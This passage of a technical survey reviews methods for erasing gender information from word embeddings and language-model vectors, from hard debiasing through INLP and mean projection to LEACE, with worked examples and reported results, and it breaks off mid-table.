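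Gonen and Goldberg expected the same results for an adversarial method that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell had published in 2018, because it relied on the same definition of bias, but they did not test it. Such a method trains a second network to predict a word's gender projection from its vector, and adjusts the vectors so that the prediction fails. On the *Metamorphosis* vocabulary, Kenna found that a version of it lowered the clustering match to 66% and the correlation with neighbours from 0.884 to 0.431, well below what projection achieved. This is only weak evidence against Gonen and Goldberg's prediction, because the vocabulary was tiny and Kenna neither ran the classifier test nor measured whether the vectors were still useful. The missing classifier test matters because a classifier still worked on GN-GloVe vectors even though their clusters had blurred.

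### Would removing more directions have worked?

Ethayarajh and colleagues gave a different diagnosis. In their view projection is sound in principle, and hard debiasing simply applied it to too few directions. They proved a theorem to back this up. Training word2vec or GloVe amounts to factorising a large table $M$ of co-occurrence statistics into word vectors and context vectors. They call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to a set $S$ of gender pairs if

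$$M_{w,x}=M_{w,y}\quad\text{for every pair }(x,y)\text{ in }S$$

so that "door", for example, is unbiased if its entries for "male" and "female" are the same. Let $B$ be the space spanned by all the differences $x-y$. The theorem states that if one subtracts from every other word its projection on $B$, the table that the new vectors imply is unbiased with respect to $S$. The result is equivalent to training on a text with no such bias in it.

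The proof is short. It assumes that the vectors reproduce the table exactly and that each context vector is the word's own vector times a constant $\lambda$. Then

$$M_{w,x}-M_{w,y}=\lambda\,w\cdot(x-y)$$

and after the projection $w$ is at right angles to every $x-y$, which makes the right-hand side zero.

Hard debiasing breaks two of the theorem's conditions. It first scales every vector to length 1, which discards information needed to reproduce the table, and it removes only the top principal component of the ten differences instead of the whole space they span. The guarantee also covers only the pairs in $S$. If "policeman" and "policewoman" differ in another direction than "man" and "woman" do, a word can be neutral towards "man" and "woman" but biased towards "policeman" and "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why words still cluster by gender after projection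 with a handful of pairs.

This is a plausible part of the explanation, but the theorem would not rule out the clusters even if all its conditions were met. It again defines "unbiased" as a relation between a neutral word and a gendered pair. In effect, it requires "nurse" to occur equally often with "man" and "woman", but does not limit how often "nurse" and "receptionist" share a context. A long enough list of pairs might widen $B$ until it also covered those shared contexts. In the toy example, that would mean deleting the second coordinate along with the first. "Receptionist" and "captain" would then both become $(0,\,0,\,0.48)$, so no classifier could tell them apart, and "nurse" would become the zero vector.

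Real embeddings have more than three dimensions, but they also lose information with each removal. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed one principal component after another from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors (FastText is a third way of training static embeddings). The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among their gender pairs, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. Removing the first brought the average projection of neutral words on the gender direction close to zero in all three embeddings. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more components, while the words' nearest neighbours changed more and more. Kresin and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1 first, so their results test projection as people commonly use it, not the theorem itself.

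Projection can remove gender information that should stay while leaving bias in place. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies that ought to survive debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". The best variant of hard debiasing raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1% on newswire and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia, yet the clusters of stereotyped words stayed largely intact on both corpora. A longer list of gendered word pairs would not obviously break up those clusters, because the directions that group "nurse" with "receptionist" need not appear in any pair that people recognise as gendered.

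## Learning which directions to remove: iterative nullspace projection (2020)

If people cannot list every direction that carries gender, a program might find the directions from examples. A classifier trained on words or texts labelled by gender will use whatever separates the two groups, even if nobody has named it. Several methods use such classifiers to decide what to remove.

### Adversarial training and the second classifier

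One of these methods is adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested it on tweets. Their network had an encoder $h$, which turned a tweet into a vector, and a classifier $c$, which used the vector for a task such as predicting whether the tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji. A second classifier, the adversary, predicted something about the author from the same vector: race (estimated from location and word choice), gender or age. Training made the adversary as accurate as possible while changing the encoder so that the adversary failed:

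$$\min_{adv}\;L\big(adv(h(x)),z\big)\qquad\qquad \min_{h,c}\;L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-L\big(adv(h(x)),z\big)$$

Here $x$ is the tweet, $y$ the task label, $z$ the protected attribute and $L$ the size of the prediction error.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. This looks like complete success, since the data were balanced and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, yet it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

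| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the excess over chance in the top row, but very little for gender. The attacker probably outperforms the adversary because it can train on fixed vectors for as long as necessary, while the encoder only has to get past the current version of an adversary that changes along with it. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties gave mixed results. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task.

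Part of the leakage was probably specific to the original dataset. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a follow-up co-written by Elazar, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) applied the gender and age attackers to new collections of text. After adversarial training, the gender attacker scored 53.7% on held-out tweets from the original collection, 52.6% and 50.7% on two other Twitter collections, and no better than chance on blogs and hotel reviews. Attackers trained on the encoder without adversarial training did about as badly on the new collections, so there was little general gender information to remove. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the leakage was largest, and they did not dispute that adversarial training can fail to remove an attribute. Together, the two papers suggest testing a removal method with a newly trained classifier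 on newly collected data, because the adversary's own score is very weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

### Repairs aimed at the clustering test

Other researchers kept hard debiasing's projection step but looked for a better direction to remove. In *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. To check, they added copies of sentences containing "boy" to a corpus and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman".

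Their method therefore removes one more direction, a principal component of the word vectors, before hard debiasing. To choose the component, it removes each candidate in turn, applies hard debiasing and repeats Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test. It then picks the one whose removal leaves clusters that match gender least, which for GloVe was the second component.

| Words of each gender | GloVe | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard Debias |
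|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 59.0% | 51.5% |
| 500 | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68.1% | 59.5% |

These figures are close to the 50% of a random split, but the method chose its direction using the same test on which it was then scored. Results on other tests were mixed. On the WEAT career and family test, the effect size was 1.53, barely below the 1.55 of hard debiasing. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a trained classifier could recover gender. But removing the extra direction evidently helped in ways beyond blurring the clusters, since in coreference resolution the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences of the harder type fell from about 29 points to 7.7, compared with 19.7 after hard debiasing.

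A similar repair shows that embeddings can score well on a clustering test and still contain gender information. Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, removed the first principal component of the 2,000 words nearest to "he" and "she". K-means clusters then matched gender for only 53% of the words, but an SVM with an RBF kernel still recovered it with 80% accuracy. Their full method first re-embeds the whole vocabulary to flatten curved structure in the space. This lowered the SVM's accuracy to 51.8%, but the career and family association remained significant, and the coreference gap was 13.9 points, about the same as the 14.4 for hard debiasing. The accuracy of a film review classifier fell from 80.9% with the original vectors to 68.5%.

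### Guarding against a class of classifiers

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). The method combines the projection of hard debiasing with the learned classifiers of adversarial training. The team also defined success more carefully than earlier work had.

Elazar and Goldberg had called an attribute "guarded" if no classifier trained on the vectors could predict it better than chance. Nobody can try every possible classifier, so Ravfogel and colleagues tied the definition to a stated class of classifiers $\mathcal H$. Given vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with attribute values $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the attribute is guarded with respect to $\mathcal H$ if

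$$\max_{f\in\mathcal H}\;\frac{\#\{i: f(x_i)=z_i\}}{m}\;\le\;\max_{k}\;\frac{\#\{i: z_i=k\}}{m}$$

An attribute is guarded against a class of classifiers $\mathcal H$ if no classifier in $\mathcal H$ predicts it better than always guessing its most common value. It is linearly guarded if $\mathcal H$ contains all linear classifiers. Anyone who claims that gender has been removed therefore has to say which classifiers cannot predict it.

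INLP aims only at linear guarding. With two classes, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result $w_1$.
2. Replace every vector $x$ with $x-(w_1\cdot x)\,w_1$. This projects it onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors whose weighted sum is zero. The classifier now gives every word the same score.
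3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, which gives $w_2$, and project again.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common value.

The projection in step 2 is the neutralising step of hard debiasing, with a learned direction in place of $g$. After $n$ rounds the whole procedure amounts to one matrix,

$$P=I-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i w_i^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The formula is this simple because each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Training starts from zero, and every update adds a multiple of some training vector. All the training vectors now lie in the earlier nullspaces, so their sum does too. Each round therefore costs exactly one dimension and leaves the others alone. The distance between two words changes in a round by at most the difference between their components along $w_i$,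 so two words that the classifier scores equally stay equally far apart.

Four invented word vectors in two dimensions show why one round may not be enough. Let the vectors with female associations be "nurse" at $(1,0)$ and "receptionist" at $(1,4)$, and those with male associations be "captain" at $(-1,0)$ and "architect" at $(-1,-4)$. A linear SVM finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. "Nurse" and "captain" are the closest opposing pair, so the boundary runs halfway between them and $w_1=(1,0)$.

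Projection sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves 0, 4, 0 and −4 in the second. The old classifier is now useless, but a new one that labels a word female if its second coordinate is above 2 gets three of the four words right. A second round removes that coordinate too, which puts all four words at the origin and erases all the information in their vectors, including gender.

### The 2019 tests after 35 rounds

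Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the 150,000 most common words of a GloVe embedding. They used the projection on $he-she$ to label 7,500 words as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral. After 35 rounds, they repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests.

| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, male or female | 100% | 49.3% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | not reported | 85.0% |
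| Overlap of k-means clusters with gender (V-measure) | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation of old score with neighbours, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |
| WEAT with first names: career, mathematics, science | "strong association" | $p$ = 0.855, 0.302, 0.761 |

INLP left almost no gender information that the linear and clustering tests could detect, far less than hard debiasing and GN-GloVe did. Yet a small neural network still identified the gender association of 85% of the words. This was expected, because INLP offers no guarantee against nonlinear classifiers. More surprisingly, a footnote reports that an SVM with an RBF kernel, the classifier used in the 2019 experiments, performed at chance, so Gonen and Goldberg's own classification test would have found no gender in these vectors. The paper does not explain why the two nonlinear classifiers differed. A kernel SVM depends heavily on how quickly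 its weights fall off with distance, and an unsuitable setting can ruin its accuracy, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

The neighbour test also found considerable remaining bias. A profession's old bias score and its neighbourhood still shared 54% of their variation after debiasing, down from 73%. This is compatible with a clustering score near zero. If tight groups of words sit at the corners of a square, with each gender at two opposite corners, k-means with two clusters will mix the genders even though every word's nearest neighbours share its gender. Linear guarding prevents a flat boundary from separating the genders across the whole vocabulary, but it leaves such local groups intact.

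INLP's main advance over hard debiasing was that it learned which directions to remove. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier recovered gender with 54.4% accuracy. It still reached 80.7% when ten hand-chosen directions were removed instead, each the difference between the words in a pair that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. The comparison may not be quite even, because a linear classifier for three classes has three weight vectors, so one round can remove more than one direction. Still, the result fits the suspicion that much of the difference between "nurse" and "captain" does not show up in pairs like "she" and "he".

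However, INLP removes anything that correlates linearly with the labels, not only gender. If male-biased words come disproportionately from the sports pages, it will remove a direction for sport too. The damage was hard to see in ordinary words. For example, the nearest neighbour of "lawyers" was still "attorneys". First names changed more. The nearest neighbour of "robert" went from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" from "anna" to "hagia". Oddly, the vectors seemed to improve overall. Their correlation with human judgements of word similarity on the SimLex-999 benchmark rose from 0.373 to 0.489, and the paper leaves the reason open.

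### Biographies and the TPR gap

Gonen and Goldberg had warned about programs that screen CVs, but they hadn't trained one. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues ran the closest large-scale test in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They collected 397,340 short online biographies, each beginning with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and trained classifiers to use the rest of the text to predict which of 28 occupations the person had. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

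Their measure is the difference between men and women in the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. For gender $g$ and occupation $y$,

$$\text{TPR}_{g,y}=P(\hat Y=y\mid G=g,\;Y=y)\qquad\qquad \text{Gap}_{g,y}=\text{TPR}_{g,y}-\text{TPR}_{\sim g,y}$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted occupation and $\sim g$ the other gender. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those whom the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see an even more male profession than the real one. Across occupations the gap followed the gender balance: the fewer women in an occupation, the worse the classifier was at recognising them.

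De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting first names, pronouns and titles narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not close them. On a sample balanced by gender within each occupation, classifiers could still tell men's scrubbed biographies from women's with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the occupation classifier gave such words more weight once the names and pronouns were gone. Gonen and Goldberg had only argued that a classifier could use substitutes for gender, and this is direct evidence that it will.

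Ravfogel and colleagues used the same data to test whether INLP makes decisions fairer. A neural classifier usually ends in a linear layer, so they applied INLP to the vectors that enter this layer and then retrained the layer. Linear guarding across a whole dataset can still leave information about the erased attribute among people with the same task label, which is called conditional leakage. Suppose women lie at $+1$ and men at $-1$ on some axis among nurses, and the other way round among surgeons. If the groups are equally large, the pattern cancels out overall, but gender is still perfectly recoverable within either profession. To reduce this leakage, the researchers trained each round's gender classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession.

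The experiment used three inputs: a list of the words present (a bag of words), summed FastText word vectors, and the output of BERT, a language model whose vectors for a word depend on the sentence around it. INLP ran for 100 rounds on the first, 150 on the second and 300 on the third. The gap in the table is the root mean square over all professions.

| Input | Accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
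|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With BERT, the gap roughly halved, but accuracy fell by almost six points. This is a real improvement on a task that resembles one that matters, and the method achieved it with the pronouns still in the text. Still, the remaining gap between men and women, typically nine or ten percentage points, is not small. Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that the retrained layer could not take gender into account, which is too strong a claim about outcomes. Linear guarding limits how well a linear classifier can predict gender, but it does not guarantee that male and female surgeons are recognized at equal rates, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

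How much accuracy INLP loses also depends on how closely the attribute and the task are linked. In an experiment with tweets, the researchers varied the share of positive tweets written in African American English, with the reverse split for negative tweets. At 50%, INLP lowered the accuracy of sentiment prediction only from 76% to 75%, and the gap between the two dialect groups from 0.19 to 0.16. At 80%, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy dropped from 84% to 67%.

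Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this kind of damage can occur even under ideal conditions. Suppose one coordinate holds profession, another holds gender, and the gender coordinate alone separates men from women perfectly. A classifier that maximises the gap between the classes will still use the profession coordinate if that widens the gap for the hardest cases.

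For example, put male surgeons at $(1,1)$, female nurses at $(-1,-1)$, male nurses at $(-1,3)$ and female surgeons at $(1,-3)$, where the first coordinate is profession and the second is gender. The gender coordinate alone gives a gap of 2 between men and women. The slanted direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives 2.83, so the SVM learns that direction. The first round of projection then harms the task by moving male surgeons and female nurses to the origin, where no classifier can tell their professions apart. It also leaves some gender information behind, because male nurses land at $(-2,2)$ and female surgeons at $(2,-2)$, which are still easy to separate.

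Kumar and colleagues also showed that enough further rounds can shrink every vector to zero. In their experiments, INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task as the task label became more correlated with the attribute, until the main classifier did no better than chance. Training each round within one profession, as in the biography experiment, should weaken this effect because the profession label then can't help predict gender.

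### One projection instead of thirty-five

The toy example with "nurse" and "captain" needed two rounds because the SVM looked only at the two words nearest the boundary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, identified this as a general weakness of INLP and proposed using all the words. Their mean projection takes the average vector of each class, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and removes the single direction

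$$w=\frac{\mu^+-\mu^-}{\|\mu^+-\mu^-\|}$$

so that the two averages coincide. In the example the averages are $(1,2)$ for the female words and $(-1,-2)$ for the male ones. After projection along their difference, "nurse" and "architect" both land at $(0.8,-0.4)$, and "receptionist" and "captain" both at $(-0.8,0.4)$. Each point holds one word of each gender, so no classifier of any kind can separate them, and one dimension of the original two remains.

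Linear classifiers gave much the same result on real vectors. On the GloVe data, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on male and female words to 50.6%, a level that INLP reached only after 14 rounds. After mean projection, a neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 85.0% after INLP, and the neighbour correlation was 0.745, compared with 0.734. Mean projection also disturbed the space less, replacing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours listed for 40 random words, while INLP replaced 43.

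INLP appeared to have two advantages, higher SimLex-999 scores and lower WEAT scores. To test whether these came from removing gender, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. The average similarity score rose to 0.478, close to INLP's 0.489. Even 35 random projections without removing gender raised it from 0.373 to 0.447, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions. Random projections lowered the WEAT scores only after a step that removed gender, but then they did about as well as the later rounds of INLP on the career test. The large p-values after 35 rounds therefore can't be attributed entirely to removing gender.

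For the biographies, the "one projection" becomes 28, one for each occupation, which is still far fewer than 150 or 300. In the researchers' rerun with FastText, mean projection reduced the TPR gap from 0.172 to 0.092 with 75.6% accuracy, and INLP reduced it to 0.103 with 73.6% accuracy. With BERT, INLP reduced the gap more, from 0.153 to 0.065, compared with 0.087 for mean projection. Overall, the results favour removing a single well-chosen direction for a single attribute, though not by every measure.

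Averages also have a weakness, because a few extreme points can shift them. Suppose that after projection nine female words lie at 1, one lies at −9, and ten male words lie at 0. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 words correctly. The researchers' alternative replaces the average with the Tukey median, a central point that outliers cannot shift far, and has a proven minimum number of errors for any linear classifier. But the Tukey median takes a great deal of computation in 300 dimensions, and the proven minimum is tiny, just 25 errors for two classes of 7,500 words. Mean projection worked far better than that in practice, but there was no proof of what equal averages guarantee.

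## Exact linear erasure with LEACE (2022–2023)

INLP deletes one classifier's direction after another, without any check on whether fewer directions would have been enough. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, turned the problem into a game. One player picks an orthogonal projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions and tries to make gender hard to predict. The other fits a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ to the projected vectors and tries to predict it anyway:

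$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(z_n,\;\theta\cdot Px_n\big)$$

Here $z_n$ is the gender label of vector $x_n$ and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The game is hard to solve because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so small improvements to $P$ lead outside the allowed set. The method, R-LACE, also allows such averages during training. It alternates small steps for the two players and ends with a matrix close to a true projection.

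On the GloVe vectors from the INLP experiments, deleting a single direction with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 50%. In the same comparison, accuracy was still above chance after INLP had deleted 20 directions. R-LACE's game has an exact solution if ordinary linear regression replaces the classifier, and the direction to delete is then the covariance between the vectors and the label. For classification, R-LACE had to search for the direction to delete.

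A year later, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that erasure for classification doesn't require a search either. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, uses a formula instead. The theorem behind it also establishes what equal averages guarantee, a question mean projection had left open.

### What equal averages guarantee

Let $X$ be a representation, $Z$ its class label, and $\mathbb E$ an average over the data. The theorem states that $Z$ is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector, which is the same as zero covariance between $X$ and $Z$:

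$$\mathbb E[X\mid Z=z]=\mathbb E[X]\;\text{ for every class } z\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)=0$$

With two classes, if a share $p$ of the examples belongs to class 1 and the class means differ by $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, the covariance between the representation and the class label is $p(1-p)\,\delta$. When both classes are present, this is zero only if the class means are equal.

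For INLP, "guarded" referred to accuracy, but Belrose and colleagues define it slightly differently, in terms of loss. They require that no linear predictor achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their penalties, which is true of the losses that logistic regression and linear SVMs minimise.

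That property, known as Jensen's inequality, gives most of the proof. Take any linear predictor $b+AX$. Replacing each vector with the mean of its class replaces the predictions in that class with their average, which cannot raise the expected loss:

$$\mathbb E\big[L(b+AX,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[L(b+A\,\mathbb E[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big]\;=\;\mathbb E\big[L(b+A\,\mathbb E[X],\,Z)\big]$$

The last step uses the assumption that all class means are equal. The right-hand side is the loss from making the same prediction for every example, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction.

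Equal class means are necessary for linear guarding as well as sufficient. Suppose there are two classes and a logistic regression starts from the best constant guess, which gives every example the probability $p$. The slope of its expected loss with respect to the weights at that point is $-\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)$. If the covariance is not zero, some small change in the weights lowers the loss, and the classifier does better than guessing. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore already had a linearly guarding method in mean projection, but could not prove it.

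This is consistent with the earlier example because it concerns loss, not accuracy. In that example, nine female words are at 1, one is at −9 and ten male words are at 0, so the averages match, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 words correctly. A logistic classifier with the score $x-0.5$ gets the same 19 words right, yet its average loss is 0.93, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess of 50%. Its confident mistake on the word at −9 adds more loss than the 19 correct answers remove. A logistic regression fitted to these words would predict 50% for every word, but someone who chose the threshold by counting errors would still recover gender.

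The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limit on 85 pairs of facial attributes, using image representations from four vision models. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5 every time. On images of new people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

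The leak is small and should shrink with more data, because the error in the estimated means depends on the ratio of dimensions to examples. The score of 0.5 is still worthless as evidence, because the theorem guarantees it. A developer's report that a linear probe fell to chance is informative only if the probe was tested on data that the eraser never saw.

### The smallest edit that does the job

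An eraser of the form $r(x)=Px+b$ changes the covariance with the label from $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$. To guard the label, $P$ only has to send every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. A matrix of zeros would do that, and would erase everything else too. LEACE therefore picks the eraser that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance $\mathbb E\|r(X)-X\|^2$. The solution is

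$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb E[X]\big)$$

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the vector and multiplies it by the whitening matrix $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Whitened data have uncorrelated coordinates and vary equally in all directions. $\Pi$ then projects the whitened vector orthogonally onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which are the directions in which the class means differ. Finally, $W^{+}$, the inverse of $W$ if one exists, converts that component back to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from $x$.

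For two classes this simplifies. Writing $\mu$ for the overall mean,

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Like mean projection, LEACE moves every vector along the difference between the class means, $\delta$. Mean projection moves each vector just far enough to remove its component along $\delta$, while LEACE uses all of the vector's coordinates to determine the distance.

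We can see why the second rule gives a smaller edit by writing the removed part of a centred vector as $AX$, with $A=I-P$. Guarding requires $A\delta=\delta$, so each row $a_i$ of $A$ can be chosen separately to minimise the variance $a_i^{\top}\Sigma\,a_i$ while keeping $a_i\cdot\delta$ equal to the $i$th entry of $\delta$. Every solution is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and stacking the rows gives the formula. Because each row is chosen separately, the same eraser remains optimal if the distance weights some coordinates more than others.

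Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because an orthogonal projection finds the closest point in a given subspace. But guarding determines only which directions must be removed, so LEACE can choose the subspace where the vectors end up. Its projection is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points in a direction that is not perpendicular to that subspace.

A two-dimensional example makes the saving concrete. Take two equally large groups whose means differ by $\delta=(1,0)$, with centred data and overall covariance

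$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x=(2x_1-x_2)/3$ and $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta=2/3$. Each vector slides by their ratio, $x_1-x_2/2$, and LEACE gives

$$r(x_1,x_2)=\left(\frac{x_2}{2},\;x_2\right)$$

The mean squared change is $\mathbb E[(x_1-x_2/2)^2]=2-1+0.5=1.5$. Orthogonal projection sends the same vector to $(0,\,x_2)$, at a cost of $\mathbb E[x_1^2]=2$.

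The difference comes from the correlation between the coordinates. Both groups have the same mean in $x_2$, so $x_2$ is safe to keep, and the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $x_2/2$. Suppose $x_1$ mixes gender with medical vocabulary, while $x_2$ measures medical vocabulary alone. Orthogonal projection removes the medical part of $x_1$ along with the gender part, whereas LEACE uses $x_2$ to fill the medical part back in.

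The two projections are the same if the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. *MidSteer* (2026) uses this to show that deleting a concept's direction from a generative model's internal vectors, a common steering method, is LEACE for standardised data.

### When the slant matters

The saving helps only some users of the vectors. In the example, $(x_2/2,\,x_2)$ and $(0,\,x_2)$ both contain only $x_2$, so a linear classifier trained from scratch can learn the same thing from either. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proved this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) for any two projections that delete the same directions, provided the new classifier is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice between oblique and orthogonal projection matters for a classifier that is not retrained, or one trained with such a penalty.

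Language models are the obvious example of a system that is not retrained after erasure. Holstege and colleagues erased stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Meta's Llama 2 7B and measured how strongly its choice between "he" and "she" still depended on them. Before erasure, one extra unit of male stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. Afterwards the factor was 0.85 with LEACE and 0.80 with an orthogonal projection, where 1 would mean no effect. The model should keep using factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The factor for factual gender fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE and to 5.90 with the orthogonal projection. The two methods therefore suppressed the stereotype about equally, but the orthogonal projection weakened the model's use of factual gender much more.

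LEACE also helps by deleting fewer directions, at most the number of classes minus one. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, it removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

However, oblique projection can lengthen a vector. In the example, $(0,1)$ becomes $(0.5,\,1)$. In early trials, Belrose and colleagues erased a concept at every layer of a language model, and the internal vectors sometimes grew until the output was no longer a number. They solved this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection. The guarantee still holds because any mixture of two matrices that send $\delta$ to zero also sends $\delta$ to zero.

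### Oracle LEACE and the danger of using the labels

LEACE needs labels only while someone is fitting it. Afterwards it applies the same formula to every vector, whether or not anyone knows the person's gender. If the labels are known for every vector, a still smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI, the research group to which Belrose belongs, calls this variant Oracle LEACE. For two classes it is

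$$x'=x+(p-z)\,\delta$$

When the two groups are the same size, the method subtracts half the difference between their means from every vector in one group and adds the same amount to every vector in the other. In the example above, each vector moves by 0.5, so the mean squared change is 0.25 instead of 1.5. The group means are now equal, so the label is linearly guarded.

EleutherAI nevertheless warns that the edit can increase the information that a nonlinear classifier can extract. The shift depends on the label, so it can leave a trace of the label in the data. Suppose a score takes only whole numbers, and women average 0.4 more than men, but the two groups overlap heavily. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.2 from every woman's score and adds 0.2 to every man's. The averages now match, but every man's score is 0.2 above a whole number and every woman's is 0.2 below one. A classifier that used the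 decimals could identify everyone's gender without error, which was impossible before the edit.

In preliminary experiments at EleutherAI, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often became better at predicting the concept than networks trained on the original data. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, found a similar effect with a related eraser that uses labels to equalise the variances and correlations of the classes as well as their means. They used it to erase class information from pictures, then trained image classifiers on the edited pictures. Simple networks learned more slowly, as intended. Two more advanced architectures performed poorly for about 16 passes through the data, then improved abruptly and ended with a lower loss than on the unedited pictures.

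Ordinary LEACE cannot backfire in this way. It computes the new vector from the old one alone, so the new vector cannot contain information about gender that the old one lacked. In Quirke and Belrose's experiments, it consistently slowed learning. EleutherAI considers Oracle LEACE most useful for editing the internal vectors of a frozen model, because a frozen model cannot adapt to the traces.

EleutherAI also derived an intermediate version, which makes the smallest edit possible for an eraser that can be any function of the vector, including a nonlinear one, but does not take the label as input. It replaces the label in the oracle formula with the probability of each class given the vector and rescales the shift accordingly. The edit cannot add information about the label, but the class probabilities are hard to estimate in high dimensions.

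### The biographies, before and after retraining

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the *Bias in Bios* biographies by erasing gender from BERT's final vector for each one. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this result but took around a hundred times as long.

They also measured the TPR gap, the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their profession. They report results for a profession classifier on the erased vectors, and for one refitted to those vectors. The paper describes the first classifier loosely, but the contrast with refitting implies that it was trained on the original vectors.

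| Vectors and classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
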